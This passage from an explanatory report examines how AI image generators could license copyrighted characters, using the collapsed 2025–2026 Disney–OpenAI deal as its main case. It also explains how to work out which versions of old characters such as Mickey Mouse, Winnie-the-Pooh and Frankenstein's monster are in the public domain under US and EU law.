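| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Signatories choose their own "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards. | The same | Required of signatories |

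## Licensing characters to an image generator

An operator that wants to allow some requests for Elsa can ask Disney for a licence, a contract in which a rights holder allows certain uses of a character and reserves the rest. The operator still needs filters under a licence. Besides detecting whether a picture shows Elsa, the software now also has to check whether the contract covers this version of her, whether Disney allows the scene, and whether the contract is still in force.

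The most prominent attempt so far to license characters to an image generator is the agreement that Disney and OpenAI announced on 11 December 2025. It collapsed before any fan could use it, but the terms they published show what a character licence has to cover.

### The terms that Disney and OpenAI announced

Disney planned to license more than 200 Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars* characters to OpenAI for three years. Users would have been able to put them into short Sora videos and pictures made with ChatGPT Images. The licence would also have covered costumes, props, vehicles and famous settings.

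Disney's license left out actors' faces and voices, so Disney described the characters as "animated, masked and creature characters". Elsa is animated, Darth Vader wears a mask and Yoda began as a puppet. Disney offered animated or illustrated versions of heroes with human faces, such as Luke Skywalker and Iron Man.

The New York Times reported that users couldn't put the characters in scenes with sex, drugs or alcohol, or have them interact with other companies' characters, according to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

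Unusually for a company granting a licence, Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation that would have given it about 0.2 per cent of the company. In return for its characters, it would have received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that there was no cash licence fee. A warrant to buy a share at $100 is worth at least $50 if the share rises to $150, but may end up worth nothing if the price falls below $100. Disney's reward for the licence would therefore have depended on OpenAI's share price rather than on how much people used its characters.

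### Turning the terms into settings

Each licence term needs a mechanism in the product to enforce it. The mechanisms in the right-hand column of the table are suggestions, because the companies never showed how they would have built them.

| Matter | What the companies announced or the press reported | What the generator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | More than 200 | A list of permitted characters, with the owner's other characters still blocked |
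| Versions | Drawn versions of heroes whom actors play on screen | Approved pictures of each version, for the output filter to compare |
| Costumes, props and settings | Included | Separate entries, because a user may want Elsa's dress without Elsa |
| Actors | No faces or voices | A check for real people's faces, and a different voice or none in videos |
| Training | Unclear | Limits on which systems can open the owner's picture files |
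| Scenes | No sex, drugs, alcohol or other companies' characters | Extra rules that apply only when a licensed character appears |
| Users' rights | Viewing and sharing. Disney+ would stream selected videos. | A notice about selling pictures, and consent for streaming |
| Term | Three years | An expiry date on every entry |
| Payment | Warrants | A count of pictures per character, if the fee depends on use |
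| Ending | Not announced | A way to block the characters again and deal with pictures already posted |

An operator would also have to tie each permission to a product and a country. A licence for ChatGPT doesn't automatically cover an outside company that uses the same model through the API. One company may own a character while another holds the rights to it in a particular market, as did the Chinese company that sued over Ultraman.

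The exclusion of actors is hard to enforce. A model learns what Luke Skywalker looks like largely from film stills, so a prompt with his name tends to produce a face like Mark Hamill's. Asking for a cartoon helps, but a good caricature of Hamill is still recognisable as him. Thanos, the purple giant from the Marvel films, was also on Disney's list. Josh Brolin played him through motion capture, and the animators worked partly from Brolin's face. An output filter that looks for photographs of real people would not block Thanos, even if the contract counted him as a likeness of Brolin.

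The license also needs to state plainly what users may do with their images. Disney spoke of fans viewing and sharing what they made, which isn't the same as selling it. A parent who prints one Elsa card for a party and a shop that prints 5,000 may start from the same picture. Nothing in the generation process separates the two uses, so this term depends mostly on the notice to users and on what Disney does about the shop.

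### A birthday request under the licence

Suppose the agreement had gone ahead, and a parent had uploaded a party photo and asked ChatGPT for "Elsa and Shrek toasting my daughter's birthday with champagne". A generator that followed the reported terms could have handled it like this:

1. The prompt check finds two characters. Elsa is on the permitted list and her entry hasn't expired. Shrek belongs to another company.
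2. The check for scenes finds alcohol.
3. The chat model explains both problems and suggests Elsa alone, with a birthday cake. The parent agrees.
4. The image model draws the new scene.
5. The output filter confirms that Elsa matches an approved version. It also looks for wine glasses, other companies' characters and anything else the contract forbids.

Step 5 could still go wrong if the photo shows a Pikachu balloon behind the girl, because it isn't obvious whether a balloon "interacts" with Elsa. If the contract doesn't define the term, an engineer will have to decide.

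An operator that licenses characters also has to change its filter tests. Refusing to draw Elsa with a cake is correct until the operator licenses the character, after which the refusal is needless and annoys both the customer and Disney. If the operator doesn't retest its filters, they may keep blocking characters it has paid to use.

### Training, and what happens on the last day

A generator can come to draw a licensed character in several ways, and the choice matters most when the licence ends.

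The cheapest method is to rely on the model's existing ability to draw the character. Most large models can draw Elsa, so the operator only has to exempt her from the filters, and can remove the exemption when the licence expires. But the model may draw her badly, for example with six fingers, and the owner may object if paying customers receive such images.

The operator can also give the model approved pictures of Elsa along with each request, or train an add-on such as a LoRA on the owner's artwork and load it only for permitted requests. When the licence ends, the operator deletes the pictures or the add-on.

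Training the main model on the owner's films is much harder to undo, as the attempts to remove Stitch showed. An owner who wants the option to leave after three years should therefore insist on a separable method, or at least settle in advance whether the operator may keep using a model trained on the owner's films.

Public accounts of the Disney agreement differ on whether it covers training. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* describes it as letting OpenAI train Sora to depict the characters. In its announcement, Disney doesn't mention training and says only that Sora and ChatGPT Images would be "drawing from" its characters, which may or may not include training.

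### How the agreement ended

Disney expected fans to start using the characters in early 2026. On 24 March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora and that the two companies were winding down their partnership. The decision seems to have been sudden. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* reports that OpenAI had published a guide to using Sora safely the day before. It also reports, citing Reuters, that Disney's team learned of the closure shortly after a joint meeting about Sora.

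Disney's licensed characters never became available to users. 404 Media reported in *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* that Disney had not yet let anyone make anything with them. Gately (2026) likewise wrote in *Three Months After Disney’s Billion-Dollar AI Bet, the Platform Shut Down* that the partnership produced nothing fans could use.

The investment didn't happen either, although some early reports treated it as complete. Disney Tourist Blog reported that two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters the transaction never closed and no money changed hands. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2026) also described the deal as never finalised. Disney's December press release had warned that the deal depended on the companies negotiating definitive agreements.

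The closure of Sora doesn't fully explain why the licence for pictures ended too. ChatGPT Images was still running, and OpenAI has since released two new versions of it. The companies could in principle have kept the licence for pictures alone, but Disney had centred its plans on video, including clips for Disney+, and may have had little interest in a licence without it. A contract that covers two products should specify what happens to one if the other closes.

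Disney said in a statement that it respected OpenAI's decision and would "continue to engage with AI platforms" (quoted in Gizmodo, *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere*, 2026).

It isn't clear how ChatGPT now responds to requests for Elsa. The planned permission ended with the partnership, so OpenAI has the same reasons to block her as it had before December 2025. Its filters may not succeed, since ChatGPT was still drawing Garfield and SpongeBob in October 2025.

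### A private model for Disney's own staff

On 9 November 2026, Disney announced a different arrangement with Adobe. Adobe is supplying Firefly Foundry, a service that builds image models around one customer's material (Adobe, 2026). Disney's creative teams use models that draw on the company's characters, settings and visual styles. Theme park designers are already trying one that turns a rough hand-drawn sketch into finished concept art. Later projects will cover visual effects and other post-production work on films, according to Manfredi's *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (2026).

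Most of the difficult settings are unnecessary when a character's owner is also the generator's user. Disney's designers, for example, may generate Elsa with a glass of champagne if their manager doesn't object, and nobody needs to count the images. The contract still has to protect other things, such as unreleased characters in the training files. It should also settle whether Adobe may use what the model has learned for anyone else, and who keeps the model if Disney and Adobe stop working together.

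Adobe calls the results "commercially safe". This claim is plausible for Disney's own characters, but a customised model usually starts from a general one, and even a model trained only on licensed photographs can still draw SpongeBob. Disney's designers therefore still need to check their concept art for other companies' characters. They also need to check for actors' likenesses, because owning Iron Man's armour doesn't give Disney unlimited use of Robert Downey Jr.'s face.

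In an earlier deal, made in 2024, the film company Lionsgate had the AI company Runway adapt Runway's models to Lionsgate's productions. According to Popular Science's *What a major movie studio’s AI deal could mean for the future*, a person with knowledge of the agreement said the adapted models would mainly enhance existing projects and wouldn't replicate actors.

Disney may also be planning to build more itself. In October, Lang (2026) reported in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* that Disney was hiring most of the staff of Character.AI, a chatbot company whose former chief executive it had already recruited. About a year earlier, Disney had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over Disney's characters.

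### Google's talks and the price of a character

Google's reported plan is much broader than either of these. In 2026 it held introductory meetings with several Hollywood studios about licensing their characters, storylines and other content to train its models and to let the public generate new material. According to MediaPost's *Google's AI Needs*, the Los Angeles Times estimated that Google could pay around $40 million for a single character, though no one has agreed to that price.

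At $40 million each, 100 characters would cost $4 billion and Disney's 200 would cost $8 billion. A package would probably cost less per character, since few of the 200 are worth as much as Elsa.

Such a licence would need heavy use to cover its cost. As a rough calculation, suppose the $4 billion covered three years, or about $1.33 billion a year, and the buyer's generator made three billion pictures a week, as ChatGPT does. If one picture in fifty showed a licensed character, there would be about 3.1 billion such pictures a year, and the licence alone would cost about 43 cents for each. That is twice the 21 cents OpenAI charges developers for a picture.

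The fee makes sense only if the characters bring in subscribers, or if Google is paying for something besides the pictures, such as training material or avoiding lawsuits from the studios. The highest statutory damages for 100 infringed works are $15 million, far less than $4 billion, but an injunction could close a whole service. A studio can also choose to claim its actual losses instead, which US courts sometimes measure by the licence fee the owner would have charged. If Google did pay $40 million for one character, other studios' lawyers would cite that figure when claiming damages.

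The studios' attitude has changed since 2024. In May 2024, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were offering studios millions for AI partnerships. According to The Star's *Alphabet, Meta offer millions to partner with Hollywood on AI* (2024), Warner Bros. Discovery was willing to license programmes from some divisions for training. Disney and Netflix were unwilling to license their content but were open to other kinds of collaboration. In December 2025, Disney announced its deal with OpenAI. After that deal collapsed, IBC reported that The Hollywood Reporter expected such agreements to go to Google.

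Google has made at least one large Hollywood deal, a $75 million partnership with the film company A24 that The Week's *Google* (2026) covered in July. But a partnership with a film company isn't a licence for the public to generate images of its characters, and A24 has few characters that are popular with children.

| | Disney and OpenAI | Disney and Adobe | Google's reported plan |
|---|---|---|---|
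| Who makes the pictures | The public | Disney's staff | The public |
| What the deal covers | More than 200 characters | Custom models built on Disney's material | Characters, storylines and other content, including for training |
| Payment | Warrants, alongside a planned $1 billion investment by Disney | Not announced | Perhaps $40 million per character |
| Outcome | Ended before launch | In use for theme park design | Introductory meetings |

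### Toys, games and anime

The toy company Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025 but didn't license Barbie or its other brands for users to generate. A toymaker's licence would need rules on logos and packaging as well as the character, because a convincing picture of a Barbie set that doesn't exist could mislead a buyer.

Game companies, like Disney, often want a generator for their own artists. Filters already block some of them from generating characters they own, as Scenario's customers found, because the filters don't distinguish rights holders from other users. A private model helps with this problem, as does a verified account that unlocks the company's own characters.

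Anime can be harder to license because a committee of publishers, broadcasters and toy companies often finances a series and shares the rights, so an operator may need approval from several companies to use one character. In October 2025, a Japanese trade body whose members include Studio Ghibli and Bandai Namco asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works to train Sora 2 without permission. It argued that Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand and that offering an opt-out doesn't meet this requirement.

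### The case for licensing

When an image generator blocks a parent's harmless request for a picture of Elsa, the parent gets no picture, Disney earns nothing, and the operator still pays for the filter. With a licence, the operator can provide the picture, and Disney gets paid and has a say over how Elsa looks and what she does. Disney has long licensed her for lunch boxes and pyjamas, for much the same reasons.

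A licence also gives the operator legal certainty that no filter can provide. A filter that misses one picture of Elsa in a hundred still lets infringing pictures through. Under a licence, most of those pictures are lawful, and the operator can concentrate on the smaller number that break the licence's rules on scenes or actors.

A licence is also useful to a studio in court. When judges weigh fair use, they may count lost licence fees as market harm if owners commonly sell permission for that kind of use. A working market for licensed AI pictures of Elsa would make it harder for the company behind an unlicensed generator to claim that it does Disney no harm. This may be partly why Disney announced its agreement with OpenAI in the same week that news broke of its letter to Google. An expert interviewed by Roytburg thought the agreement had made OpenAI "indispensable" to Hollywood, but that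 assessment proved premature about three months later.

404 Media drew the opposite lesson from the collapse, that audiences don't want AI-generated videos on a service they pay for. That may be true, but the Disney agreement is poor evidence for it because nobody could try the licensed characters. The business problem was Sora itself, which used a lot of computing power that other OpenAI teams wanted.

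### Objections from artists and performers

The people who design a character usually have no say in the licence, because a studio's employees normally create characters as part of their job and the studio owns the copyright from the start. The artist who designed Elsa's plait may get nothing from a $40 million deal, even though the generated images could reduce demand for such artists.

Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks, has urged artists to negotiate for consent, credit and pay as AI spreads. Lang (2026), in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*, pointed out that Katzenberg left the question of displaced jobs mostly unanswered. His advice is sound for an artist with bargaining power, but an animator between contracts has little and can hardly ask for a share of a character she drew ten years ago.

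A studio could still pay a character's artists a share of the licensing fee, voluntarily or through a union contract. If it set aside 5 per cent of a $40 million fee, the artists would share $2 million. Dividing the money would cause arguments, since hundreds of people work on an animated film, but the film industry already divides other income among large groups. Sharing the fee would help with pay, but it wouldn't let artists who object to AI on principle refuse the use of their work.

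SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, responded cautiously to the Disney agreement. In a statement that Fanboy Factor reposted, the union said both companies had contacted it and promised to meet their obligations to performers. It said it "remains vigilant" and supported Disney's objections to Google. Its position is consistent if its complaint is about permission rather than AI itself. The exclusion of faces and voices met its main concern, though it would have been harder to say how far the exclusion applied to characters like Thanos.

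By March 2026 the union also wanted a tax on AI characters in films to discourage studios from using them, according to Bloomberg's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). Its executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. Such a tax would apply to studios' own productions. A fan who makes a picture of Groot isn't replacing an actor in a film, so the union has a weaker case for charging consumer generators, unless the studio then streams the results, as Disney planned to do on Disney+.

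### Smaller generators and smaller owners

High licence prices favour large operators. A start-up with a birthday-card app can't pay $40 million to license Elsa, so it has to refuse requests for her, while Google can sell images of her. Exclusive agreements make this worse, because even a rival with the money can't buy a licence. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* described the Disney agreement as exclusive.

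Disney can fairly answer the complaint about price by saying that it has never had to license Elsa to every company that asks, and that a small card printer can't afford a license either. This answer is less convincing if the large operators first became popular by drawing the characters without permission and could then afford to pay for them.

Fees based on use would help small companies. If Disney charged ten cents a picture, an app that made 20,000 Elsa cards a year would owe $2,000. The app would also have to count the pictures honestly and apply the same rules about which scenes are allowed as a large operator, which is a burden for a small company. A large operator could do that work instead by offering licensed characters through its API. The app would then pay the operator the license fee along with the price of each picture, but it would depend on a competitor for its best-selling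 product.

The music industry has gone further in licensing several generators. The three largest record labels have made agreements with the music generators Klay, Udio and Suno, and some of these agreements settled lawsuits. Characters belong to far more owners, while these three labels control a large share of commercial recordings, so a few contracts cover a lot of music.

Operators won't approach the illustrator with the fox in a waistcoat, because negotiating a contract with her would cost more than the fox could earn. At two cents a picture, 20,000 pictures a year would bring her $400. A standard online licence could make even that amount worthwhile. She would tick boxes to set terms for permitted scenes, sales and training, and upload reference pictures. She could also use the form to refuse a licence, and the operator could then use her reference pictures to block the fox.

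## Finding which version of an old character is free to use

An operator doesn't need a licence for a character in the public domain. But a character that has stayed popular for a century has usually changed, and copyright may still cover the changes. In the United States, anyone can now draw the Mickey Mouse of 1928, but Disney owns the copyright in the wizard's-hat Mickey from *Fantasia* (1940) until the end of 2035. An operator therefore has to check when each of a character's features first appeared to tell a free version from a later protected one.

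### How long copyright lasts

For works published before 1978, US copyright lasts up to 95 years from publication and runs to the end of the calendar year. Jenkins and Boyle's *Public Domain Day 2025*, an annual survey from Duke University, adds 96 to the year of publication, and the work becomes free on 1 January of the resulting year. A cartoon from 1929 has therefore been free since 1 January 2025.

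Some works became free to use much sooner. Until 1978 a publisher had to print a copyright notice on a work, and the owner of a work from before 1964 also had to renew the copyright after 28 years. Many owners failed to do so. Proving that a copyright lapsed means searching old, incomplete records, so people often have to assume that the work is still protected. In 1996 the United States restored copyright in some foreign works that had lost it this way.

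Copyright in a work made by a company's employees since 1978 generally lasts 95 years from publication, so Elsa, who first appeared in 2013, stays protected until the end of 2108. For an individual's work from the same period, it lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years.

The UK and the EU protect old works, like new ones, for the author's life plus 70 years. Adding 71 to the year of the author's death gives the year the work becomes free there. Tintin first appeared in 1929 and is free in the United States, but his creator Hergé died in 1983, so the character stays protected in the EU until 2054. Courts generally apply the law of the country where someone uses the work, so a generator with users in Ohio and Belgium has to check Tintin's status under both US and Belgian law.

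### The dating procedure

Popeye shows how to date a character.

1. **Find the first publication.** Popeye first appeared in 1929, in the newspaper strip *Thimble Theatre*.
2. **List the features shown there.** He already had the sailor suit, the pipe, the huge forearms with an anchor tattoo, the gruff manner and superhuman strength.
3. **Date each later feature.** The earliest strip that Jenkins and Boyle found in which he credits spinach for his strength is from June 1931.
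4. **Work out when each copyright expires.** The 1929 features became free in 2025. By the formula, the spinach would follow in 2027, but Jenkins and Boyle found no renewal for the 1931 strip. If they are right, the spinach has been free for decades.
5. **Ask whether any later feature still under copyright is original enough to be protected.** A feature that is merely different doesn't qualify. Copyright doesn't cover general ideas, trivial changes or the stock elements of a genre.

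The list in the second step has to leave out anything known only from later versions, which is easy to include by mistake. The first Superman comic came out in 1938, but two advertisements had already shown a man in a costume holding up a car. In a 2008 case, the owner of the advertisements argued that they gave it rights to the whole character. The court disagreed, because the black-and-white pictures showed only a very strong man in a leotard and cape. They didn't show the blue suit, the red S or his leaps over tall buildings.

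### Why a later version protects only its additions

This procedure depends on a rule from *Silverman v. CBS, Inc.* (1989), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Stephen Silverman wanted to write a Broadway musical about the characters from *Amos 'n' Andy*, a hugely popular radio comedy, first broadcast in 1928, in which two white men played Black characters. CBS refused him a licence. The scripts from before 1948 were free to use because nobody had renewed their copyright, but CBS owned the later ones.

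The court held that Silverman could use the names, stories and characters as the early scripts developed them. CBS's copyrights covered only the "increments of expression" that its later works added. Silverman still had to pay about $19,400 in damages and legal fees because he had copied dialogue from a later script.

The judges also considered CBS's television series, in which viewers could see the characters as well as hear them. They thought the pictures had probably added something protectable, but not every visible feature was new. For instance, the early scripts had made clear that the characters were Black, so CBS couldn't claim that feature. A specific enough written description can therefore make a visual feature free to use.

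Arthur Conan Doyle's estate tested the rule again over Sherlock Holmes. By 2013 the copyright in 50 of the 60 Holmes stories and novels had expired, but the last ten stories, from 1923 to 1927, were still protected. The estate had got a publisher to pay $5,000 to license an anthology of new Holmes stories. When the anthology's co-editor, Leslie Klinger, prepared a second volume, the estate threatened to keep it out of the big bookshops, and he sued.

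In *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd.* (2014), the estate argued that Sherlock Holmes was a "round" character whom Doyle hadn't finished developing until the last story, so the whole character should stay protected until that story's copyright ended. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit found no legal basis for this. Copyright in the late stories covered only what they added, such as Holmes's new fondness for dogs and Watson's second marriage. Posner pointed out that the estate was asking for 135 years of protection for the Holmes of 1887. He also thought its rule would encourage authors to keep adding to old characters to prolong their copyright instead of inventing new ones.

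The estate's better argument was that nobody could separate the additions from the rest in practice. Posner replied that if the early and late Holmes were indistinguishable, the late stories had added nothing to protect. His reply is logically sound, but it doesn't make the additions any easier to list. The judges in *Silverman* declined to identify every protected element of *Amos 'n' Andy* and left that for a later dispute. Posner assumed, without deciding, that Holmes's liking for dogs was original enough to protect.

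According to Smithsonian magazine's *Happy Public Domain Day to All Who Celebrate!*, the owner of Betty Boop still claims the fully developed character, although the 1930 version became free to use in 2026. The claim fits the rule if it covers only features added after 1930, but if it covers all of Betty Boop, the owner is making the argument that the Doyle estate lost.

### Two owners in one film

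*Silverman* and *Klinger* concern an old work that is free to use and a newer one that isn't. The reverse can also happen, as in the Supreme Court case *Stewart v. Abend* (1990). Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* (1954) was based on a Cornell Woolrich magazine story. Woolrich had also promised the film-makers the rights for the story's second 28-year term, but he died before he could renew the copyright. His executor renewed it and sold the rights to Sheldon Abend for $650 and a share of the proceeds. The film's owners then re-released *Rear Window* without Abend's permission and took in $12 million.

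The court ruled for Abend. As in the Batmobile case, whatever an adaptation takes from an earlier work still belongs to that work's owner, however closely the two are combined. Checking whether an old character is free to use therefore means checking both the adaptation and the work it was based on, because a film can lose its copyright while the play it was based on is still protected.

The copyright in Universal's *Dracula* (1931) expires at the end of 2026, but parts of the film may not be free to use then. *Universal Studios' Dracula and Frankenstein's Entry into the Public Domain* (2025), a post on the hobby blog Nerdly Pleasures, points out that the film may derive from a 1927 stage play as well as from Bram Stoker's novel. If the play's copyright lasts longer than the film's, anything the film took from the play stays protected.

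### When free pictures don't make a free character

The strictest of these decisions concerns *The Wizard of Oz* and *Gone with the Wind*. Before the films came out in 1939, the studio sent posters and photographs of the actors in costume to cinemas, newspapers and magazines without the required copyright notice. A group of companies known as AVELA later cut the characters out of these pictures and licensed the images for shirts, lunch boxes and figurines. Warner Bros., which owned the films, sued AVELA.

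In *Warner Bros. Entertainment, Inc. v. X One X Productions* (2011), the Eighth Circuit agreed with AVELA that the publicity pictures were in the public domain, but not that this made the characters free to use. The pictures didn't show how the characters spoke or moved, and the characters' looks varied because artists had coloured black-and-white photographs by hand, often in whatever colours they liked. Dorothy sometimes wore a red dress and black slippers, and the Scarecrow's costume ranged from yellow to black. The court concluded that only the exact pictures were free to use.

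It then sorted AVELA's products into three groups:

| Product | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One publicity picture, or part of one, printed on a shirt or lunch box | Lawful | A new surface normally adds nothing of the film character. |
| A publicity picture combined with another, or with a phrase from the book | Infringing | The combination evokes the film character more strongly than the separate parts do. |
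| A figurine based on a publicity picture | Infringing | The makers had to add details, such as the back of the figure, and chose ones that matched the film. |

The second result is surprising because L. Frank Baum's book and the photograph of Judy Garland were both free to use. AVELA still infringed the film's copyright by putting the photograph on a shirt with the book's line "There's no place like home." Although neither part came from the film, the court found that the combination expressed the film's Dorothy.

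This can be reconciled with *Silverman* and *Klinger* because the early radio scripts and Holmes stories contained fully developed characters, which became free to use when those works did. The Oz photographs contained only "pictures of the actors in costume". An operator should therefore check whether the free material establishes the character or only includes a picture of it. If it's only a picture, a generated image risks infringing, because it will nearly always add details, and the model may have learned those details from the film.

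Loeb & Loeb's *Warner Bros. Entertainment, Inc. v. X One X Productions* (2016) reports that the same court later upheld an award of $2.57 million against the companies for copyright infringement.

### Mickey Mouse

Mickey became partly free to use in the United States on 1 January 2024, when the copyrights on *Steamboat Willie* and the silent version of *Plane Crazy* expired. The last column of the table is a judgement about each feature, not a ruling.

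| Feature | First published | Free in the US from | Could it be protected until then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white mouse with round ears, a long thin tail and shorts | 1928 | 2024 | Already free |
| White gloves | 1929 | 2025 | Already free |
| Speech (his first words were "Hot dogs!") | 1929 | 2025 | Already free |
| Anything new in the 1930 cartoons | 1930 | 2026 | Already free |
| Red shorts | Merchandise of the early 1930s, colour cartoons from 1935 | 2031 at the latest | Doubtful. Colouring a pair of shorts is a small change. |
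| Redesigned face, with pupils in white eyes | About 1939 | About 2035 | The face as a whole, probably. Pupils alone, no, because *Plane Crazy* had already shown them. |
| Sorcerer's robe and pointed hat | *Fantasia*, 1940 | 2036 | Yes, as a combination. Wizards' hats are much older than Mickey. |

The early Mickey looks rather different from the modern one. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that some scholars call the early version "rat-like". A user who types "Mickey Mouse" probably means the modern version.

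Advice on which features to avoid goes out of date quickly, so an operator that keeps a feature list has to update it every New Year. When the 1928 films entered the public domain, the law firm Lewis Silkin cited the *Fantasia* Mickey as a version that was still protected and listed white gloves among his features. New York State Bar Association's *Steamboat Willie Enters Public Domain* also warned about the gloves. A year later, the gloves were free to use. Nine more Mickey cartoons followed in January 2026, according to Axios' *Betty Boop, Mickey Mouse works enter the public domain in 2026* (2025).

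The dates apply only to the United States. Jenkins notes in *Mickey, Disney, and the Public Domain* that *Steamboat Willie* appears to be free to use in some other countries and protected in others.

### Winnie-the-Pooh

A. A. Milne wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh* (1926), and E. H. Shepard drew the pictures. In the US, the book's copyright ran from publication, so the text and drawings both became free to use in 2022. In countries where copyright lasts for the creator's life plus 70 years, the text becomes free in 2027 and the drawings in 2047, because Milne died in 1956 and Shepard in 1976.

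| Feature | First published | Free in the US from | Free in the UK and EU from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milne's bear: his name, his slow wits, his love of honey and his friends | 1926 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Shepard's drawings of him, mostly without clothes | 1926 | 2022 | 2047 |
| Tigger, from *The House at Pooh Corner* | 1928 | 2024 | 2027 for the text, 2047 for the drawings |
| The red shirt | Reportedly 1932 | 2028, if that date is right and the owner renewed | Depends on who designed it |
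| Disney's smooth yellow bear and the songs | Disney's first Pooh film, 1966 | 2062 | Depends on when the people who made them died |

From 1 January 2027, a British publisher will be able to print Milne's stories, but not with Shepard's pictures. For the next 20 years, British users may draw a honey-loving toy bear called Pooh, or commission new drawings from the text, as long as the drawings don't copy Shepard's bear, which is the one most readers of the book would recognise.

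Pooh's red shirt shows why the third step of the procedure matters. It is often traced to a picture record from 1932, decades before Disney's first Pooh film, though people usually think of it as Disney's. Western Sydney University's *The first Mickey Mouse is now in the public domain* attributes the shirt to Disney's version and notes that a horror film made soon after 2022 left it out. If the 1932 origin is correct, the shirt becomes free in 2028 instead of 2062, or is already free if nobody renewed the copyright.

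Pooh's red shirt may not be protectable at all, because putting a plain shirt on a bear is close to a trivial change and children's books are full of animals in clothes. But a court would compare the whole figure, and a yellow bear with a smooth outline, a short red shirt and no trousers looks like Disney's Pooh. The makers of the Pooh horror film were sensible to avoid the shirt, even if a judge might have let them keep it.

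### Frankenstein's monster

Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, so her monster is free to use everywhere. The version most people picture comes from Universal's 1931 film, in which Boris Karloff played the monster. The film's US copyright runs until 31 December 2026, and CBS News lists the film among the works that become free to use in 2027.

| Feature | First published | Free in the US from |
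|---|---|---|
| A man-made creature about eight feet tall, with yellow skin, flowing black hair and black lips | Novel, 1818 | Already free |
| Eloquent speech and a taste for Milton | Novel, 1818 | Already free |
| Flat-topped head, heavy brow and electrodes in the neck | Film, 1931 | 1 January 2027 |
| Dark, badly fitting suit, thick boots and wordless grunts | Film, 1931 | 1 January 2027 |
| The monster's few words, and a bride with white streaks in her hair | *Bride of Frankenstein*, 1935 | 2031 |
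| Green skin | Not visible in the black-and-white film. Colour posters and later products show it. | Depends on the first colour picture, and may be too trivial to protect |

The novel's monster and the film's monster share so few visible features that a careful artist can easily draw one without copying the other. A monster drawn strictly from Shelley's description, with long hair and no bolts, might disappoint a user who asked for Frankenstein's monster, but it is the cautious choice until the end of December 2026.

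Universal's claim is stronger for some of the film's features than for others. A large man in a dark suit and a monster that grunts are both stock figures. The flat head with the electrodes is much more distinctive, and Universal would surely have relied on it in court. The question will matter less from January, though features added in the sequels will stay under copyright for some years.

The monster also has the face of a real actor, Karloff. Santa Clara University warns that a performer's estate may still control the use of the performer's likeness in advertising and merchandise after a film's copyright ends. A T-shirt showing Karloff in the make-up may therefore need his estate's permission. A picture of a flat-headed monster with someone else's features avoids that problem.

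### What trademark can still forbid

Trademark protection doesn't depend on these dates. Michigan Public (2024) quotes the Harvard law professor Ruth Okediji as saying that it "has no end", provided the mark stays distinctive. Disney owns trademarks in Mickey's name and in several pictures of him, so it can stop a toy shop from calling itself Mickey Mouse, or a film from suggesting that Disney made or approved it.

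A new story may still use the 1928 mouse as a character, and call him Mickey, if buyers won't think the story comes from Disney. Jenkins and Boyle recommend naming the real maker prominently and adding a disclaimer. Trademark rights also depend on the kind of product. The media company Hearst owns "Popeye" as a trademark for comic strips, amusement parks and clothing, among other things, but the restaurant chain Popeyes can still use its similar name to sell fried chicken. Hearst also applied to register pictures of Popeye as trademarks, but as of November 2024 it hadn't succeeded because it hadn't yet used them to identify its products.

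An owner can lose a trademark by not using it, though Disney is unlikely to lose its Mickey Mouse trademarks this way. CBS took *Amos 'n' Andy* off the air in 1966 after civil rights groups objected to it, and said it might bring the programme back if the social climate changed. The Second Circuit praised CBS's motives but held that it had abandoned the marks because it had not used them for 21 years and had no plans to resume.

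The main limit on using trademark law to replace an expired copyright comes from the Supreme Court's *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* (2003). Fox had let the copyright in a 1949 television series about the Second World War expire. Dastar copied the series, cut it to about half its length and sold it on video under its own name. Fox and its licensees argued that Dastar was misleading buyers about the "origin" of the videos, which the Lanham Act forbids.

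The Supreme Court decided that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical product, in this case Dastar's tapes, not whoever created the content. Otherwise an owner could use trademark law to control a work whose copyright had expired, which the court called "a species of mutant copyright law". The court also thought a broader meaning would be impractical, because a seller of the film *Carmen Jones* might have to credit the studio, the writer of the musical, the composer of the opera and the author of the original novel.

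Jenkins and Boyle take *Dastar* to mean that trademark owners can't stop people from putting a public-domain character in a book or film. This reading of the court's principle is reasonable but goes beyond the facts of the case. Dastar had removed Fox's name, whereas someone who draws Mickey uses a picture the public already connects with Disney. The court also left room for false advertising claims. A birthday card company has a strong position if it prints the 1928 Mickey inside a card, but a weak one if it prints him on the back, where its logo would usually go.

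## How generators treat characters with free and protected versions

Name filters and concept removal treat a character as one thing, which a generator either may or may not draw. Winnie-the-Pooh is at least two. In the United States anyone may draw the toy bear from the 1926 book, while Disney still owns what its films added, and users ask for both by the same name. (Milne's title has hyphens and Disney's usually doesn't, but a filter can't rely on users to type them.)

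Many famous characters have both free and protected versions. He and colleagues tested image generators on 50 "copyrighted characters", and at least ten of those names also belong to figures who are free to use in the United States: Cinderella, Mickey Mouse, Peter Pan, Piglet, Puss in Boots, Rapunzel, Snow White, Thor, Tinker Bell and Winnie-the-Pooh. They note in an appendix that the 1928 Mickey is free, but their score has no separate category for him, so a generator could lose a point for correctly drawing the old version. *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) largely avoided this problem by favouring recent films and games, which are more likely to be under copyright. That choice makes sense in a study of copying, but it leaves characters like Pooh untested.

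### What testers got

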